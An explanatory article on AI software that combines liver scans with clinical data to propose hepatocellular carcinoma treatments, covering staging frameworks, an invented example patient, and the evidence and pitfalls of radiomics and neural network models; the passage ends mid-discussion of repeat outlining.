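# AI tools for choosing liver cancer treatment: how they combine scans with patient data, how they can mislead physicians, and what evidence they need

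## The treatment decision and the information it needs

Hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC) is the most common cancer that starts in the liver. It is the third-leading cause of cancer death worldwide, and fewer than 25% of patients survive five years after diagnosis, according to UT Southwestern's *New framework developed for treating liver cancer* (2026). Most patients first have cirrhosis, which is scarring of the liver from years of viral hepatitis, alcohol or fat accumulation. Treatments range from surgery to drugs, and many hospitals choose among them at a tumour board, where surgeons, hepatologists, radiologists and oncologists agree on a plan for each patient. Research groups now build software that combines the CT or MRI scan with blood tests and clinical notes and proposes a treatment to the board. Judging such a proposal requires some knowledge of what the board has to consider besides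 the tumour.

### Two diseases in one organ

Unlike most cancers, HCC usually grows in an organ that is already failing. The patient therefore has two diseases, either of which can be fatal, and treating the cancer can worsen the liver disease. Survival depends on both tumour burden and hepatic reserve (how much working liver remains), as *Validation of Modified Albumin‐Bilirubin‐Tumor Stage as a Prognostic Model* notes. Cutting out a tumour also removes working liver, and blocking the artery that feeds a tumour can deprive the surrounding tissue of blood. A patient with little reserve may then decompensate, developing jaundice, ascites (fluid in the abdomen) or encephalopathy (confusion caused by toxins that the liver fails to clear). The scarred tissue can also keep producing new tumours after the first is gone.

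A hypothetical 61-year-old man illustrates the decision. He has cirrhosis from steatotic liver disease, a fat-related condition that often accompanies obesity and type 2 diabetes. His scan shows two tumours, 4.5 cm and 2 cm across, in different lobes of the liver. They have not invaded blood vessels or spread elsewhere. His albumin is 34 g/L, his bilirubin is 28 µmol/L, and his INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, is 1.2. His alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a protein that many of these tumours release, is 300 ng/mL. His platelet count is 85 × 10⁹/L, while a healthy adult's is at least 150 × 10⁹/L. He has no ascites or encephalopathy. He scores 0 on the ECOG performance status scale, which runs from 0 (fully active) to 5 (dead).

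Physicians summarise his liver function with two scores. The older one, Child-Pugh, gives one to three points for each of five items, which *All You Need to Know About TACE* lists as bilirubin, albumin, clotting, ascites and encephalopathy. He gets one point for bilirubin (under 34 µmol/L), two for albumin (between 28 and 35 g/L) and one each for the other three. The total of 6 puts him in class A, which covers 5 and 6 points; class B runs from 7 to 9 and class C from 10 to 15. The second score, ALBI, uses only albumin and bilirubin:

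ALBI = 0.66 × log₁₀(bilirubin in µmol/L) − 0.085 × (albumin in g/L)

His score is 0.66 × 1.447 − 0.085 × 34 = 0.955 − 2.890 = −1.93. Lower scores mean better liver function. He is in grade 2, which covers scores above −2.60 and up to −1.39.

The two scores respond differently to small changes near a threshold. If the invented patient's bilirubin rose from 28 to 36, he would move to Child-Pugh class B, but his ALBI score would shift by only 0.07. ALBI also distinguishes between patients whom Child-Pugh puts in the same class. *Atezolizumab Plus Bevacizumab Treatment for Patients With Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes 113 people with intermediate-stage disease, of whom 94 were in Child-Pugh class A. Their median ALBI was −2.43, and the middle half ranged from −2.69 to −2.06. At −1.93, the invented patient would fall in the worst quarter of that group despite being in Child-Pugh class A.

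### The treatments and what rules them out

Resection means cutting out the tumour with a margin of liver around it. The guidelines that *Update on Resection Strategies for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compares all require preserved liver function, a fit patient and enough liver left after surgery. They differ on portal hypertension, which is raised pressure in the vein from gut to liver caused by scar tissue obstructing the flow. European and American guidelines generally advise against surgery once the pressure gradient reaches 10 mmHg or varices (swollen veins, often in the gullet) appear. The Asia-Pacific guidelines are less strict, and they also allow resection of several tumours where it is technically feasible. The argument for the stricter limit is that patients with this degree of portal hypertension have more complications after surgery and shorter long-term survival (Reig, Forner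 and colleagues, 2022, *BCLC strategy for prognosis prediction and treatment recommendation*).

Nobody has measured the invented patient's pressure gradient, but his low platelet count suggests that it is high, because portal hypertension enlarges the spleen, which then traps platelets. *HVPG signature* describes an older European and American rule for small single tumours, which made resection the first choice only if bilirubin was normal and either the platelet count was at least 100 or the gradient was below 10 mmHg. He would not meet the bilirubin or platelet criterion. A Japanese team might still discuss surgery. *Tumor Number and Model for End‐Stage Liver Disease Score as Selection Criteria* (Yen, Yong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japanese guidelines consider resection for up to three tumours, but it also cites an Italian finding that a MELD score above 9 signals too little liver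 reserve for resection. MELD combines bilirubin, INR and creatinine, a kidney measure, and his bilirubin and INR would give him a score of at least about 10 even if his kidneys were healthy.

Transplantation removes both the tumours and the cirrhosis, so in principle it is the most attractive option for a patient with several tumours. The usual limit for multifocal disease, from the Milan criteria, is three nodules of no more than 3 cm each. The invented patient's larger tumour exceeds that size. Some centres apply wider criteria, but recurrence is then more common. Vascular invasion and spread outside the liver rule out a transplant, according to the *Report from the 26th Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference*, and an AFP of 1,000 ng/mL or more usually does too. Many of the other factors are not biological. *Open, laparoscopic, and robotic liver resection for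 hepatocellular carcinoma* lists donor availability, allocation rules and local policy alongside the patient's other illnesses. A patient outside the limits can sometimes qualify after "downstaging", treatment that shrinks the tumours until they fit.

In ablation, a physician inserts a needle into the tumour to destroy it, usually with heat. Ablation spares more of the liver than surgery and works best on small tumours. Weiskirchen and Lonardo (2026), in *From algorithm to dialogue*, say it is mainly for single tumours of up to 3 or 4 cm, while *The State of the Art in Combination Locoregional and Systemic Treatment Strategies* reports the best results below 5 cm. The tumour's position also matters, because heat can injure a nearby gallbladder, bowel or large vein. Uncontrolled ascites, an uncorrectable clotting disorder or decompensated liver function rules out ablation. The invented patient's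 2 cm tumour would probably suit ablation, but the 4.5 cm one falls between the two papers' size limits.

Transarterial chemoembolisation (TACE) takes advantage of the fact that HCC gets its blood mainly from the hepatic artery, whereas the rest of the liver is supplied mostly by the portal vein. *Interventional Radiology in the Management of Primary Liver Malignancies* explains that a radiologist threads a catheter into the artery feeding the tumour, delivers chemotherapy and then blocks the vessel, which exposes the tumour to the drug and cuts off its blood supply. TACE depends on blood still flowing through the portal vein. *The role of radiological interventions in hepatocellular carcinoma before liver transplantation* gives absolute contraindications for patients awaiting a transplant: a Child-Pugh score of 8 or more, ascites that resists treatment, bilirubin above 3.0 mg/dL (about 51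 µmol/L), severely impaired portal flow, poor kidney function, abnormal vessels that make the arterial route unworkable, and extensive tumour in both lobes. The last criterion requires judgement, since the invented patient has tumour in both lobes but few radiologists would call two nodules extensive.

According to the *Vietnamese expert consensus on the treatment of hepatocellular carcinoma with transarterial chemoembolization*, the decline in liver function after TACE may also limit which drugs a patient can have next, and ALBI grade 2 or Child-Pugh B predicts worse survival. The invented patient has ALBI grade 2 and is one point short of Child-Pugh B.

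Two treatments use radiation. In transarterial radioembolisation (TARE), the radiologist delivers radioactive beads through the same arterial route, and in external-beam radiotherapy (EBRT), a machine aims a beam from outside the body. Weiskirchen and Lonardo report good multi-year survival for both in selected early-stage patients, but the data come from pooled and prospective series that are prone to selection bias. In intermediate disease, both are reasonable when TACE is not feasible or has failed. Randomised evidence can also be outdated by the time it is available. A phase 3 trial described in NEJM Journal Watch added focused radiotherapy to the drug sorafenib in Child-Pugh A patients who could not have resection, ablation or TACE. The trial began when sorafenib was the standard first drug, but immunotherapy combinations have since replaced it.

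Those combinations pair an immune checkpoint inhibitor, which releases a brake on the patient's immune cells, with a second drug. Unlike local treatments, they act throughout the body, so they can reach tumour that has entered blood vessels or spread. Patients still need a working liver. According to the 2022 paper by Reig and colleagues, patients given atezolizumab with bevacizumab should have compensated Child-Pugh A function and no high-risk signs of bleeding on endoscopy, and severe autoimmune disease or an earlier transplant may prevent treatment. The invented patient would therefore need an endoscopy before being offered this pair, since low platelets and varices often occur together. The cause of his cirrhosis may also weaken his response. Weiskirchen and Lonardo note that responses are generally stronger in virus-related HCC than in tumours that follow fatty liver disease.

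Treating the tumour mostly does harm when the liver has failed and no transplant is possible, or when the patient is too ill for treatment. These patients instead receive supportive care, which focuses on symptoms.

### How BCLC turns findings into a stage

The Barcelona Clinic Liver Cancer (BCLC) system organises these options by sorting patients into five stages, based on tumour, liver function and performance status, and linking each stage to a first-line treatment. *BCLC strategy for prognosis prediction and treatment recommendations* (Reig, Sanduzzi-Zamparelli and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version, which keeps the five stages of the 2022 edition. Some authors call it "BCLC 2025" because it appeared online in October 2025, before its print publication in March 2026. Weiskirchen and Lonardo report the survival figures below, which are medians with optimal therapy.

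| Stage | Who belongs there | First-line approach | Expected median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One tumour of 2 cm or less, preserved liver function, no cancer symptoms | Ablation or resection | Over 5 years |
| A | One tumour of any size, or up to three of 3 cm or less; preserved liver function, no cancer symptoms | Resection, ablation or transplant | Over 5 years |
| B | Multifocal tumour beyond stage A; preserved liver function, no cancer symptoms | TACE for well-selected patients; transplant or drugs for some | Over 2.5 years |
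| C | Vascular invasion, spread or cancer symptoms (ECOG 1–2); preserved liver function | Immunotherapy combination | About 2 years |
| D | End-stage liver function without the option of a transplant, or ECOG 3–4 | Supportive care | Under 1 year |

The new version clarifies the border between stages A and B. Multifocal intermediate-stage disease now means either more than three nodules, or up to three with at least one larger than 3 cm. The invented patient meets the second criterion because he has two tumours, one of which measures 4.5 cm. The clarification is useful because the Vietnamese consensus, which summarises BCLC 2022 and several regional guidelines, defines the TACE population as patients with more than three nodules of at least 3 cm each, which would exclude him.

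He is therefore in stage B, where the default treatment is TACE. But suppose his clinic letter says he has been tired since the spring, and the physician attributes this to the tumour and records ECOG 1 instead of 0. He then moves to stage C, because stages 0, A and B are only for patients without cancer-related symptoms. The default changes from TACE to an immunotherapy combination, even though his scan and blood tests are the same.

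Whether his ECOG score of 1 is right depends on what is causing his tiredness. In the 2022 edition, Reig and colleagues specify that performance status should reflect symptoms of the tumour, not those the patient already had from other illnesses. They concede that the two are hard to tell apart when the liver itself may be the cause. A 61-year-old with cirrhosis, and perhaps diabetes and bad knees, has several reasons to be tired. A program that copies the ECOG score from his record relies on the judgement of whoever entered it, and in his case the stage depends on that judgement.

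Physicians do not have to follow the BCLC default. The 2022 edition describes "treatment stage migration", in which a patient's particular profile leads the board to choose a treatment normally used for a more advanced stage. It also divides stage B into three groups: patients who might meet a centre's extended transplant criteria, patients with defined tumours and good portal flow who suit TACE, and patients with diffuse disease who should have drugs. The invented patient could belong to either of the first two groups, depending partly on which hospital he attends.

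The 2022 version made atezolizumab with bevacizumab the first choice for stage C. The 2026 version lists four combinations as preferable to sorafenib (atezolizumab with bevacizumab, tremelimumab with durvalumab, ipilimumab with nivolumab, and camrelizumab with rivoceranib) but does not rank them. No trial has compared the four head to head. The trials that tested them differed in which patients they admitted, where they recruited, and how many of their patients were not in stage C, and a trial that enrols more stage B patients will report longer survival even if its drug is no better. Software that ranks the four combinations and gives an expected survival for each would need some other source for the ranking.

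### CUSE, and what lies outside the stage

For decisions where the evidence is insufficient, the update adds a framework called CUSE, short for complexity, uncertainty, subjectivity and emotion. Clínic Barcelona, the hospital where the BCLC group works, defines complexity as the variety of clinical and personal factors that affect the choice, and uncertainty as the lack of conclusive data about treatments and the patient's prognosis. Subjectivity covers the patient's preferences and values, as well as the team's interpretation of the science. Emotion covers the effects of the illness and the decision, along with what the people involved have learned from earlier experience.

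Reig and colleagues ask the team to define the goal of treatment, grade each option and note the gaps in its evidence, match the options to the patient's other illnesses and values, and choose a plan with dates for review. The goal comes first because longer survival, tumour control and quality of life may call for different treatments. Weiskirchen and Lonardo note that the wording changes from the "best" option to the "optimal" one where direct comparisons are missing. The BCLC group also plans an AI tool built on CUSE.

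Much of this information is missing from the data that software usually receives. A scan and blood tests describe part of the complexity, but they do not show whether the invented patient would accept the wait and the operation that a transplant involves, or whether he can travel for repeated infusions.

### BEACON-HCC, a rival framework

Not all specialists accept BCLC's allocations. In August 2026, *BEACON-HCC* (Singal, Agopian and colleagues, 2026) set out a North American alternative, which 20 experts had developed through rounds of feedback and voting. According to UT Southwestern, where the hepatologist Amit Singal co-led the work, the main differences are that BEACON-HCC takes account of tumour biology, offers curative surgery to more patients, both at diagnosis and after a good response to other treatment, and includes combinations of drugs with local therapy. The tumour biology it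 considers includes biomarkers, the tumour's appearance on scans and how far it has grown into blood vessels.

BCLC and BEACON-HCC disagree most sharply over vascular invasion. Mark Yarchoan, the other co-leader, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Liver Cancer Experts Co-Author New Treatment Framework for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) that BCLC treats it as advanced disease and recommends drugs alone. He cites a prospective trial at his hospital in which selected patients with vascular invasion went on to have potentially curative resection. The invented patient has no vascular invasion, so the other dispute, over surgery after a good response, matters more to him. BCLC classes any surgery, ablation or transplant that follows immunotherapy as an "alternative sequence" without robust proof, to be decided case by case. BEACON-HCC gives such surgery more weight.

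The group tested its framework on 29 real cases. The 20 authors and 18 outside specialists each chose an initial treatment from brief clinical details and images. Agreement was 96.6% (28 of 29 cases) with BEACON-HCC and 72.4% (21 of 29) with BCLC, a difference of seven patients. A 95% confidence interval for the BCLC figure is roughly 54% to 85%.

The comparison is also partly circular. AASLD's *HEPATOLOGY Publishes Landmark North American Framework to Advance Treatment Decisions* (2026), a statement from the American liver society whose journal published the paper, describes agreement with "independent" expert decisions, but according to the two universities' accounts, the test included the authors' own choices. The outside specialists were also North American, and the framework is meant to describe North American practice. A high score is therefore expected, and it does not show whether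 patients would live longer under BEACON-HCC than under BCLC. HCPLive's *New Liver Cancer BEACON-HCC Framework Shows 96.6% Concordance in Pilot* (2026) reports that the authors call the pilot an initial step. They plan to validate the framework on prospective data.

The two camps overlap. Singal and two of his co-authors, Kelley and Salem, also signed the 2026 BCLC update. Both camps have commercial ties. Yarchoan consults for several makers of liver cancer drugs, and many of the BCLC authors declared similar links in 2022. The differences between the frameworks make software harder to build and test, because a tool trained to reproduce one will seem wrong about some patients to a physician who follows the other.

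### What a prediction measures

Studies of such software report their results in a few standard measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance on yes-or-no outcomes such as death within three years. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died in that time than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the model ranks every such pair correctly. The C-index, or concordance index, applies the same idea to the time until an event. For death, it is the share of pairs in which the patient who died first had the higher predicted risk, leaving out pairs in which follow-up ended too early to tell who died first.

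Both measures depend only on how the model ranks patients. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 should die. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every predicted risk would not change the AUROC or the C-index, but patients whose real risks of death were 20%, 40% and 60% would be told 10%, 20% and 30%. A board needs accurate risks to weigh a dangerous operation against a milder treatment.

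A hazard ratio compares the rates at which an event happens in two groups, among those who have not yet had it. The TALENTACE trial compared TACE alone with TACE followed by atezolizumab and bevacizumab in 342 patients. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Atezolizumab and bevacizumab after transarterial chemoembolisation prolongs progression free survival* gives a hazard ratio of 0.71 for progression of the cancer or death, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.92. Averaged over the trial, these events occurred at a rate about 29% lower in the combination group. The median time without progression or death rose by about 61%, from 7.03 months to 11.30, so the reduction in rate should not be read as the percentage of time gained. Weiskirchen and Lonardo warn that for several TACE combinations, longer control of the tumour has not clearly led to longer life.

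TALENTACE assigned treatments at random, so its hazard ratio estimates the effect of the added drugs. Prediction models also include hazard ratios, for factors such as albumin or tumour size, but these don't estimate a treatment's effect. A ratio of 0.71 for a blood test means only that patients with one result fared better than patients with another.

This is the difference between prognosis and treatment effect. Prognosis is a patient's expected outcome under the treatment he is given. A treatment effect is the difference between his expected outcomes under two treatments. If x stands for everything known about the patient, and Y(TACE) and Y(drugs) stand for how long he would live under each treatment, the effect is the expected value of Y(TACE) − Y(drugs) for patients with that x. A model can predict prognosis very well without providing any information about the treatment effect. In another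 invented example, one patient has a 70% chance of surviving three years with TACE and 65% with drugs, while a second has a 30% chance with TACE and 40% with drugs. A model trained on patients who had TACE could predict the 70% and the 30% exactly, but its output would not show that the second patient would do better on drugs.

Many published models are of this kind. *Development of a weighted Alpha-Fetoprotein tumor burden score-integrated nomogram*, for instance, uses data from 862 people who all received ablation at one Beijing hospital. The model can estimate how long someone will live after ablation, but it cannot show whether ablation is preferable to surgery because the data include no patients who had surgery instead.

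When data pool patients who had different treatments, differences in survival may reflect the patients as well as the treatments. *Differential survival benefit of curative versus non-curative intent treatment* reports unadjusted survival in a real-world cohort. In stage A, 68% of the 140 patients who received curative treatment were alive at three years, compared with 36% of the 295 who received only non-curative treatment. The treatment may explain some of that gap, but physicians offer surgery, ablation and transplants to people with stronger livers and fewer other illnesses, who would have lived longer anyway.

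The same caution applies to the BCLC benchmarks. Expected median survival is more than 2.5 years for stage B and about two years for stage C, but these figures describe different groups of people under different treatments. Changing the invented patient's ECOG score from 0 to 1 does not shorten his survival by half a year, and the gap between the stages does not measure how much longer he would live with TACE than with immunotherapy. His board needs a forecast for him under each treatment, but his medical record will only ever contain the outcome of the one he receives.

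## Extracting information from CT and MRI

Software that proposes a treatment from a scan first converts the scan into numbers. On CT, each small block of tissue (a voxel) has a brightness in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. The program lines up several images of the same liver and marks out the liver and its tumours. It then either calculates a fixed list of measurements from the voxel values or passes the values to a neural network. A mistake at any of these steps can affect the proposed treatment.

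### Contrast phases

Many liver tumours barely show on a plain scan, so a radiographer injects a contrast agent into an arm vein and scans the liver several times as the agent circulates. *CT-based deep learning prediction of complete response in intermediate-stage hepatocellular carcinoma* (Dana, Vardazaryan and colleagues, 2025) used a typical CT schedule, with a late arterial phase 35 to 40 seconds after the injection, a portal venous phase 35 seconds later and a delayed phase at five minutes.

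HCC brightens early because of the arterial blood supply that makes TACE possible. Contrast reaches the portal vein later, after passing through the gut and spleen. By the portal venous phase, the surrounding liver has brightened, while the tumour, which has little portal supply, is losing the contrast it received earlier. The tumour then looks darker than the liver, which radiologists call washout. The term is slightly misleading because part of the change comes from the liver getting brighter.

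Suppose the invented patient's larger tumour measures 110 HU in the arterial phase and his liver 65 HU, so the tumour is 45 HU brighter. In the portal venous phase, the tumour measures 95 HU and the liver 115 HU, so the tumour is 20 HU darker. Sarfati, Bône and colleagues (2026) measure arterial brightening and washout this way in *An interpretable deep learning method for early hepatocellular carcinoma diagnosis*, using the median brightness of each region.

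If the radiographer scans too early, the tumour might measure only 75 HU and the liver 60. The difference falls to +15 HU, and the program calculates weak arterial brightening for a tumour with a rich arterial supply. A fixed delay is least reliable in patients with slow circulation. The hospitals in the study by Dana and colleagues could instead start the arterial scan 20 seconds after the aorta reached 100 HU. In a good late arterial scan, the portal vein has begun to brighten but the hepatic veins, which drain the liver, have not. Software can measure these vessels to check the timing and reject a bad scan, but later processing cannot recover a phase that the scanner missed.

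### Alignment and outlining

The liver moves with each breath, so a 2 cm tumour may lie at a different height in each phase of the scan. Sarfati and colleagues' program shifts the images up and down until the liver outlines overlap as much as possible. This corrects vertical movement, but not rotation or a change in the liver's shape. A radiologist can spot remaining misalignment by laying one phase over another and looking for doubled vessels.

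Outlining, or segmentation, determines which voxels count as tumour and which as liver. Sarfati and colleagues used outlines that radiologists had drawn by hand, which they concede would be impractical in routine care. In *Radiomics-based prediction of HCC response to atezolizumab/bevacizumab* (Rodriguez, Vellala and colleagues, 2025), a physician outlined tumours with semi-automated software and a radiologist corrected the result. They outlined only the largest tumour in each patient, so they would have left out the 2 cm tumour in the invented patient's other lobe.

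Small errors in the outline matter more in small tumours. If the outline of a spherical 2 cm tumour is 1 mm too wide all round, the enclosed volume is 33% too large, and a quarter of the voxels labelled as tumour are really liver. For the 4.5 cm tumour, the same error means that about 12% of the labelled voxels are liver. The simplest safeguard is to show the outline on the scan, so that a radiologist can see whether it includes a vessel, a cyst or healthy tissue.

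### Radiomics

Radiomics means calculating many numerical features from the outlined region. *The application and challenges of artificial intelligence in imaging-based precision treatment* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes features of shape, overall brightness distribution, texture, and the image after mathematical transformation. Rodriguez and colleagues calculated 107 features for each tumour.

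Entropy is a common one. It measures how evenly the brightness values spread across a set of ranges, or bins:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Take eight pixels with values of 62, 68, 71, 90, 95, 110, 118 and 140 HU, and bins 25 HU wide:

| Bin (HU) | Pixels | pᵢ | −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–74 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.531 |
| 75–99 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 100–124 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
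| 125–149 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The entropy is the sum of the last column, 1.91 bits. It would be 0 if all eight pixels fell in one bin and 2 if they were spread equally over the four bins. Researchers use entropy as a rough measure of how mixed the tissue in a tumour is, since living tumour, dead tissue and fat differ in brightness.

Entropy depends on the bin width and the outline as well as on the tumour. With bins 50 HU wide, the same eight pixels have an entropy of 0.95. A uniform tumour has an entropy of 0, but the 1 mm error around the 2 cm tumour would make a quarter of the outlined voxels liver. If that liver falls in another bin, the entropy rises to 0.81.

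Entropy calculated this way also ignores where the pixels are. A checkerboard of dark and bright pixels has the same entropy as an image with one dark half and one bright half. Texture features can distinguish these images. Many of them use a co-occurrence matrix, which counts how often each pair of brightness levels appears side by side. In the checkerboard, every side-by-side pair has one dark pixel and one bright pixel.

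With more than a hundred features and a similar number of patients, some features will match the outcome by chance. Researchers therefore train the prediction model on a subset of the features. Rodriguez and colleagues kept 14 of their 107. If researchers choose the subset using data from the patients they later test the model on, the test result will be too favourable.

### Neural networks

A convolutional neural network analyses the voxels directly. It moves a small grid of weights across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the voxels they cover and adds up the products. Further layers repeat the operation on the results, and a final layer produces a probability. During training, the computer adjusts the weights to reduce errors on patients whose outcomes are known.

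Neural networks remove the need to define features in advance, but no single weight corresponds to something a radiologist would recognise, such as washout. They have also not clearly predicted better. *Medical imaging-derived artificial intelligence for prognostic stratification and treatment response prediction* (Lei, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 27 TACE studies that found no significant difference in performance between deep learning and conventional radiomics.

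Sarfati and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called dLI-RADS. It follows LI-RADS, the scheme radiologists use to grade how likely a liver nodule is to be HCC. dLI-RADS uses tumour size, three simple brightness measurements and the outputs of four neural networks. It estimates whether a nodule is HCC but does not predict how a known HCC will respond to treatment. It also excludes nodules larger than 4 cm, so it could assess only the smaller of the invented patient's tumours.

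dLI-RADS classified 67 of 84 nodules from European hospitals correctly, compared with 62 for the radiologists' LI-RADS grading. In a Korean hospital, it put 99 of 106 cancers in its highest category, while the radiologists put 83 in theirs. It also wrongly put 17 of the other 65 Korean nodules in its highest category, although 39 of the 65 were simple cysts or lipomas, which are usually easy to recognise. The data contained no LI-RADS features for these 65 nodules, so the study cannot show whether radiologists would have raised fewer false alarms. Five of the researchers work for Guerbet, a maker of contrast agents.

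The method is only partly interpretable, as its developers acknowledge. Its most useful input is a conventional "black box" network that estimates the probability of HCC. That network alone had an AUROC of 0.71 on the European test nodules, compared with 0.76 for all eight inputs together. The simple measurements are still useful for catching errors. If a radiologist sees a bright tumour but the measured arterial difference is near zero, someone should check the scan phase, the image alignment and the tumour outline.

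### What models try to infer

Microvascular invasion means that tumour cells have entered vessels too small to see on a scan. A pathologist normally finds it in tissue removed at surgery. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MRI-based deep learning model for early TACE response prediction in HCC*, note that it is associated with spread and poor prognosis, and that TACE provides no surgical specimen to examine. With a reliable prediction before treatment, a surgeon might take a wider margin, or a board might favour resection over ablation. The prediction should not move the invented patient to BCLC stage C, which requires vascular invasion visible on the scan.

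Other models predict early recurrence after ablation. A high predicted risk would justify closer follow-up. Lei and colleagues list one model that used only CT images from 288 patients and had an AUROC of 0.92 in training and 0.90 and 0.84 in two test groups. The AUROC of another, which combined MRI with clinical data from 289 patients, fell from 0.93 to 0.74.

Models of TACE response usually predict the result on a later scan. Under the mRECIST criteria, a complete response means no part of the tumour still brightens in the arterial phase, and a partial response means the brightening part has shrunk by at least 30% in diameter. If a model predicted no response to TACE, the invented patient's board might start with drugs and spare his liver repeated procedures. If a model predicted no response to atezolizumab plus bevacizumab, the board might consider another immunotherapy combination or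 a local treatment. Like any prognosis, these predictions do not show that the alternative would work better for him.

### Evidence on TACE response

*The use of machine learning in transarterial chemoembolisation/transarterial embolisation* (Soni, Soopramanien and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven studies published up to June 2024, with 4,017 patients, all from China. The pooled AUROC was 0.85 for tumour response and 0.70 for survival at three years. Results for individual patient groups ranged from 0.55 to 0.98.

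The pooled AUROC of 0.85 is probably too high. The reviewers generally used the best AUROC from each study, and a statistical test showed significant publication bias among the response studies, meaning that favourable results were more likely to be published. The reviewers also used validation groups when a study had no test group, so the pooled figure does not describe performance at new hospitals alone.

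The pooled AUROC of 0.70 for survival is weak evidence about scans, because only three studies measured survival and the largest, with 1,758 patients, used AFP, albumin, bilirubin and tumour size but no radiomic features. That study's AUROC was also 0.70.

Soni and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low in five studies and low to moderate in two, using QUADAS-2, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests that was not designed for machine learning. Dana and colleagues say that most of the 17 TACE studies in an earlier review had a high risk of bias on QUADAS-AI, a version adapted to AI. Soni and colleagues read 59 papers in full, excluded 37 and included seven, but do not account for the other 15. Two of the seven studies share three authors and describe nearly identical groups, one of 310 patients with 273 men and the other of 313 with 272 men. The review's total of 4,017 patients may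 therefore count some people twice.

A newer study that tested its model at other hospitals had weaker results. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on MRI scans from 168 patients. Using images alone, it had an AUROC of 0.76 in 42 other patients at the same hospital, but only 0.65 and 0.63 at two outside hospitals. At the smaller outside hospital, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.76, so the model may have done no better than chance there. Adding clinical data raised the AUROCs at the outside hospitals to about 0.80 and 0.82.

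The counts at the larger outside hospital show how little a network with an AUROC of 0.65 helps a board. The published percentages imply that 77 of the 189 patients there (41%) responded to TACE, and that the network predicted a response in 120 patients, of whom 60 (50%) responded. Patients predicted to respond were therefore only nine percentage points more likely to do so than the hospital's patients overall. The scanners alone may not explain the drop in performance, since about 86% of these patients had several tumours, compared with 55% of the training group.

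Dana and colleagues predicted complete response, a stricter target, in 93 previously untreated patients at two hospitals. Their CT network had an AUROC of about 0.86 in cross-validation, which involves repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Specificity was about 90%, but sensitivity was 43% with arterial images and 57% with portal venous ones. If a board offered TACE only to patients predicted to respond completely, it would withhold the treatment from roughly half of those who would have done so.

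Some models have higher scores because they also use scans taken after treatment has started. Lei and colleagues describe one for TACE with an AUROC of 0.93 in validation. Such a model might help physicians decide whether to repeat TACE, but the invented patient's tumor board has to decide before the first session.

### Evidence on atezolizumab plus bevacizumab

At the 2025 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), Hui-Chuan Sun of Fudan University presented a study of 240 patients who had received this combination as their first drug treatment. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that his team trained a radiomics model on MRI scans from 161 patients at one Shanghai hospital and tested it on 79 from 13 other Chinese centres. A neural network drew the tumour outlines, and two radiologists corrected them.

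The AUROC was 0.91 in training and 0.83 at the other centres. This external result is much better than that of the MRI network for TACE, and using 13 centres makes the result less likely to depend on one hospital's equipment. But only 18 of the 79 test patients responded, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.70 to 0.95. Adding a fat-related sign that radiologists scored by eye raised the test AUROC by 0.01, far less than that uncertainty.

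Rodriguez and colleagues studied the same drugs in 103 patients from six hospitals in Germany and Austria. The AUROC of their image-only model fell from 0.92 in training to 0.64 in testing. Judging from the published percentages, the test group had 26 patients, eight of whom had a tumour that progressed, and the model identified three of those eight. Its accuracy was 73%, but predicting disease control for everyone would have been 69% accurate. The researchers also checked each possible number of features on both the training and the test patients, so even 0.64 may be too high.

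The two studies define success differently. Sun's team counted only tumours that shrank enough to qualify as a response. Rodriguez and colleagues also counted stable disease, and in 43 of their 70 successes the tumour had stayed about the same. *From Theory to Practice*, a review of biomarkers for advanced HCC, concludes that no radiomic tool has yet been validated enough for clinical use.

### Scanners, scars and hospitals

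CT scanners share the Hounsfield scale, but their images still differ in noise, sharpness and slice thickness. Several studies in the TACE review used slices 5 mm thick and resampled them to 1 mm. Resampling standardises voxel size but doesn't restore the detail lost between the original slices. Ordinary MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so the same tissue can have different values on two machines. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore normalised brightness before calculating features.

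Differences between scanners become misleading when they coincide with differences in outcome. In the study by Dana and colleagues, 15 of the 71 patients scanned on one scanner model (21%) had a complete response, compared with 10 of the 22 scanned on other models (45%). A rule that used only the scanner model, and nothing about the tumour, would have an AUROC of about 0.61. The numbers are small and there is no evidence that the network used this shortcut, but cross-validation would not reveal it if it had, because the training and test sets include patients scanned on the same scanners.

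The German and Austrian data contain a similar pattern. The cancer was under control in 21 of 24 patients in Magdeburg but only four of 12 in Mannheim, so a model could gain accuracy by picking up image features that identify the hospital. Rodriguez and colleagues divided their patients at random, which would normally put patients from the same hospital in both the training and test data. Researchers can check for this problem by training a separate model to predict the hospital from the features, and by leaving out one whole hospital at a time and testing the original model on it. If the hospital is easy to predict and the original model performs much worse on the one left out, it has probably learned patterns specific to the hospitals it was trained on.

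Earlier treatment causes a different kind of error. Ablation leaves a scar with its own texture, and surgery changes the liver's shape. Conventional TACE uses iodised oil, which stays bright on CT and can look like arterial contrast. An unenhanced scan helps distinguish the two because the oil is bright even without contrast. Dana and colleagues excluded patients with previous HCC treatment, whereas 63 of the 103 patients in the German and Austrian study had already been treated. If the invented patient returns after one session of TACE, a model trained only on untreated tumours no longer applies to him. The program should check his treatment history against its entry criteria before giving a result.

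### What harmonisation and repeat outlining can repair

Two readers can outline the same tumours independently to show how much a feature depends on who drew the border. Researchers often summarise the result with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which in its simplest form is the variance between patients divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between repeated outlines. If entropy has a variance of 0.09 between patients and 0.03 between outlines, the ICC is 0.09/0.12, or 0.75, so a quarter of the variation comes from the outlining.

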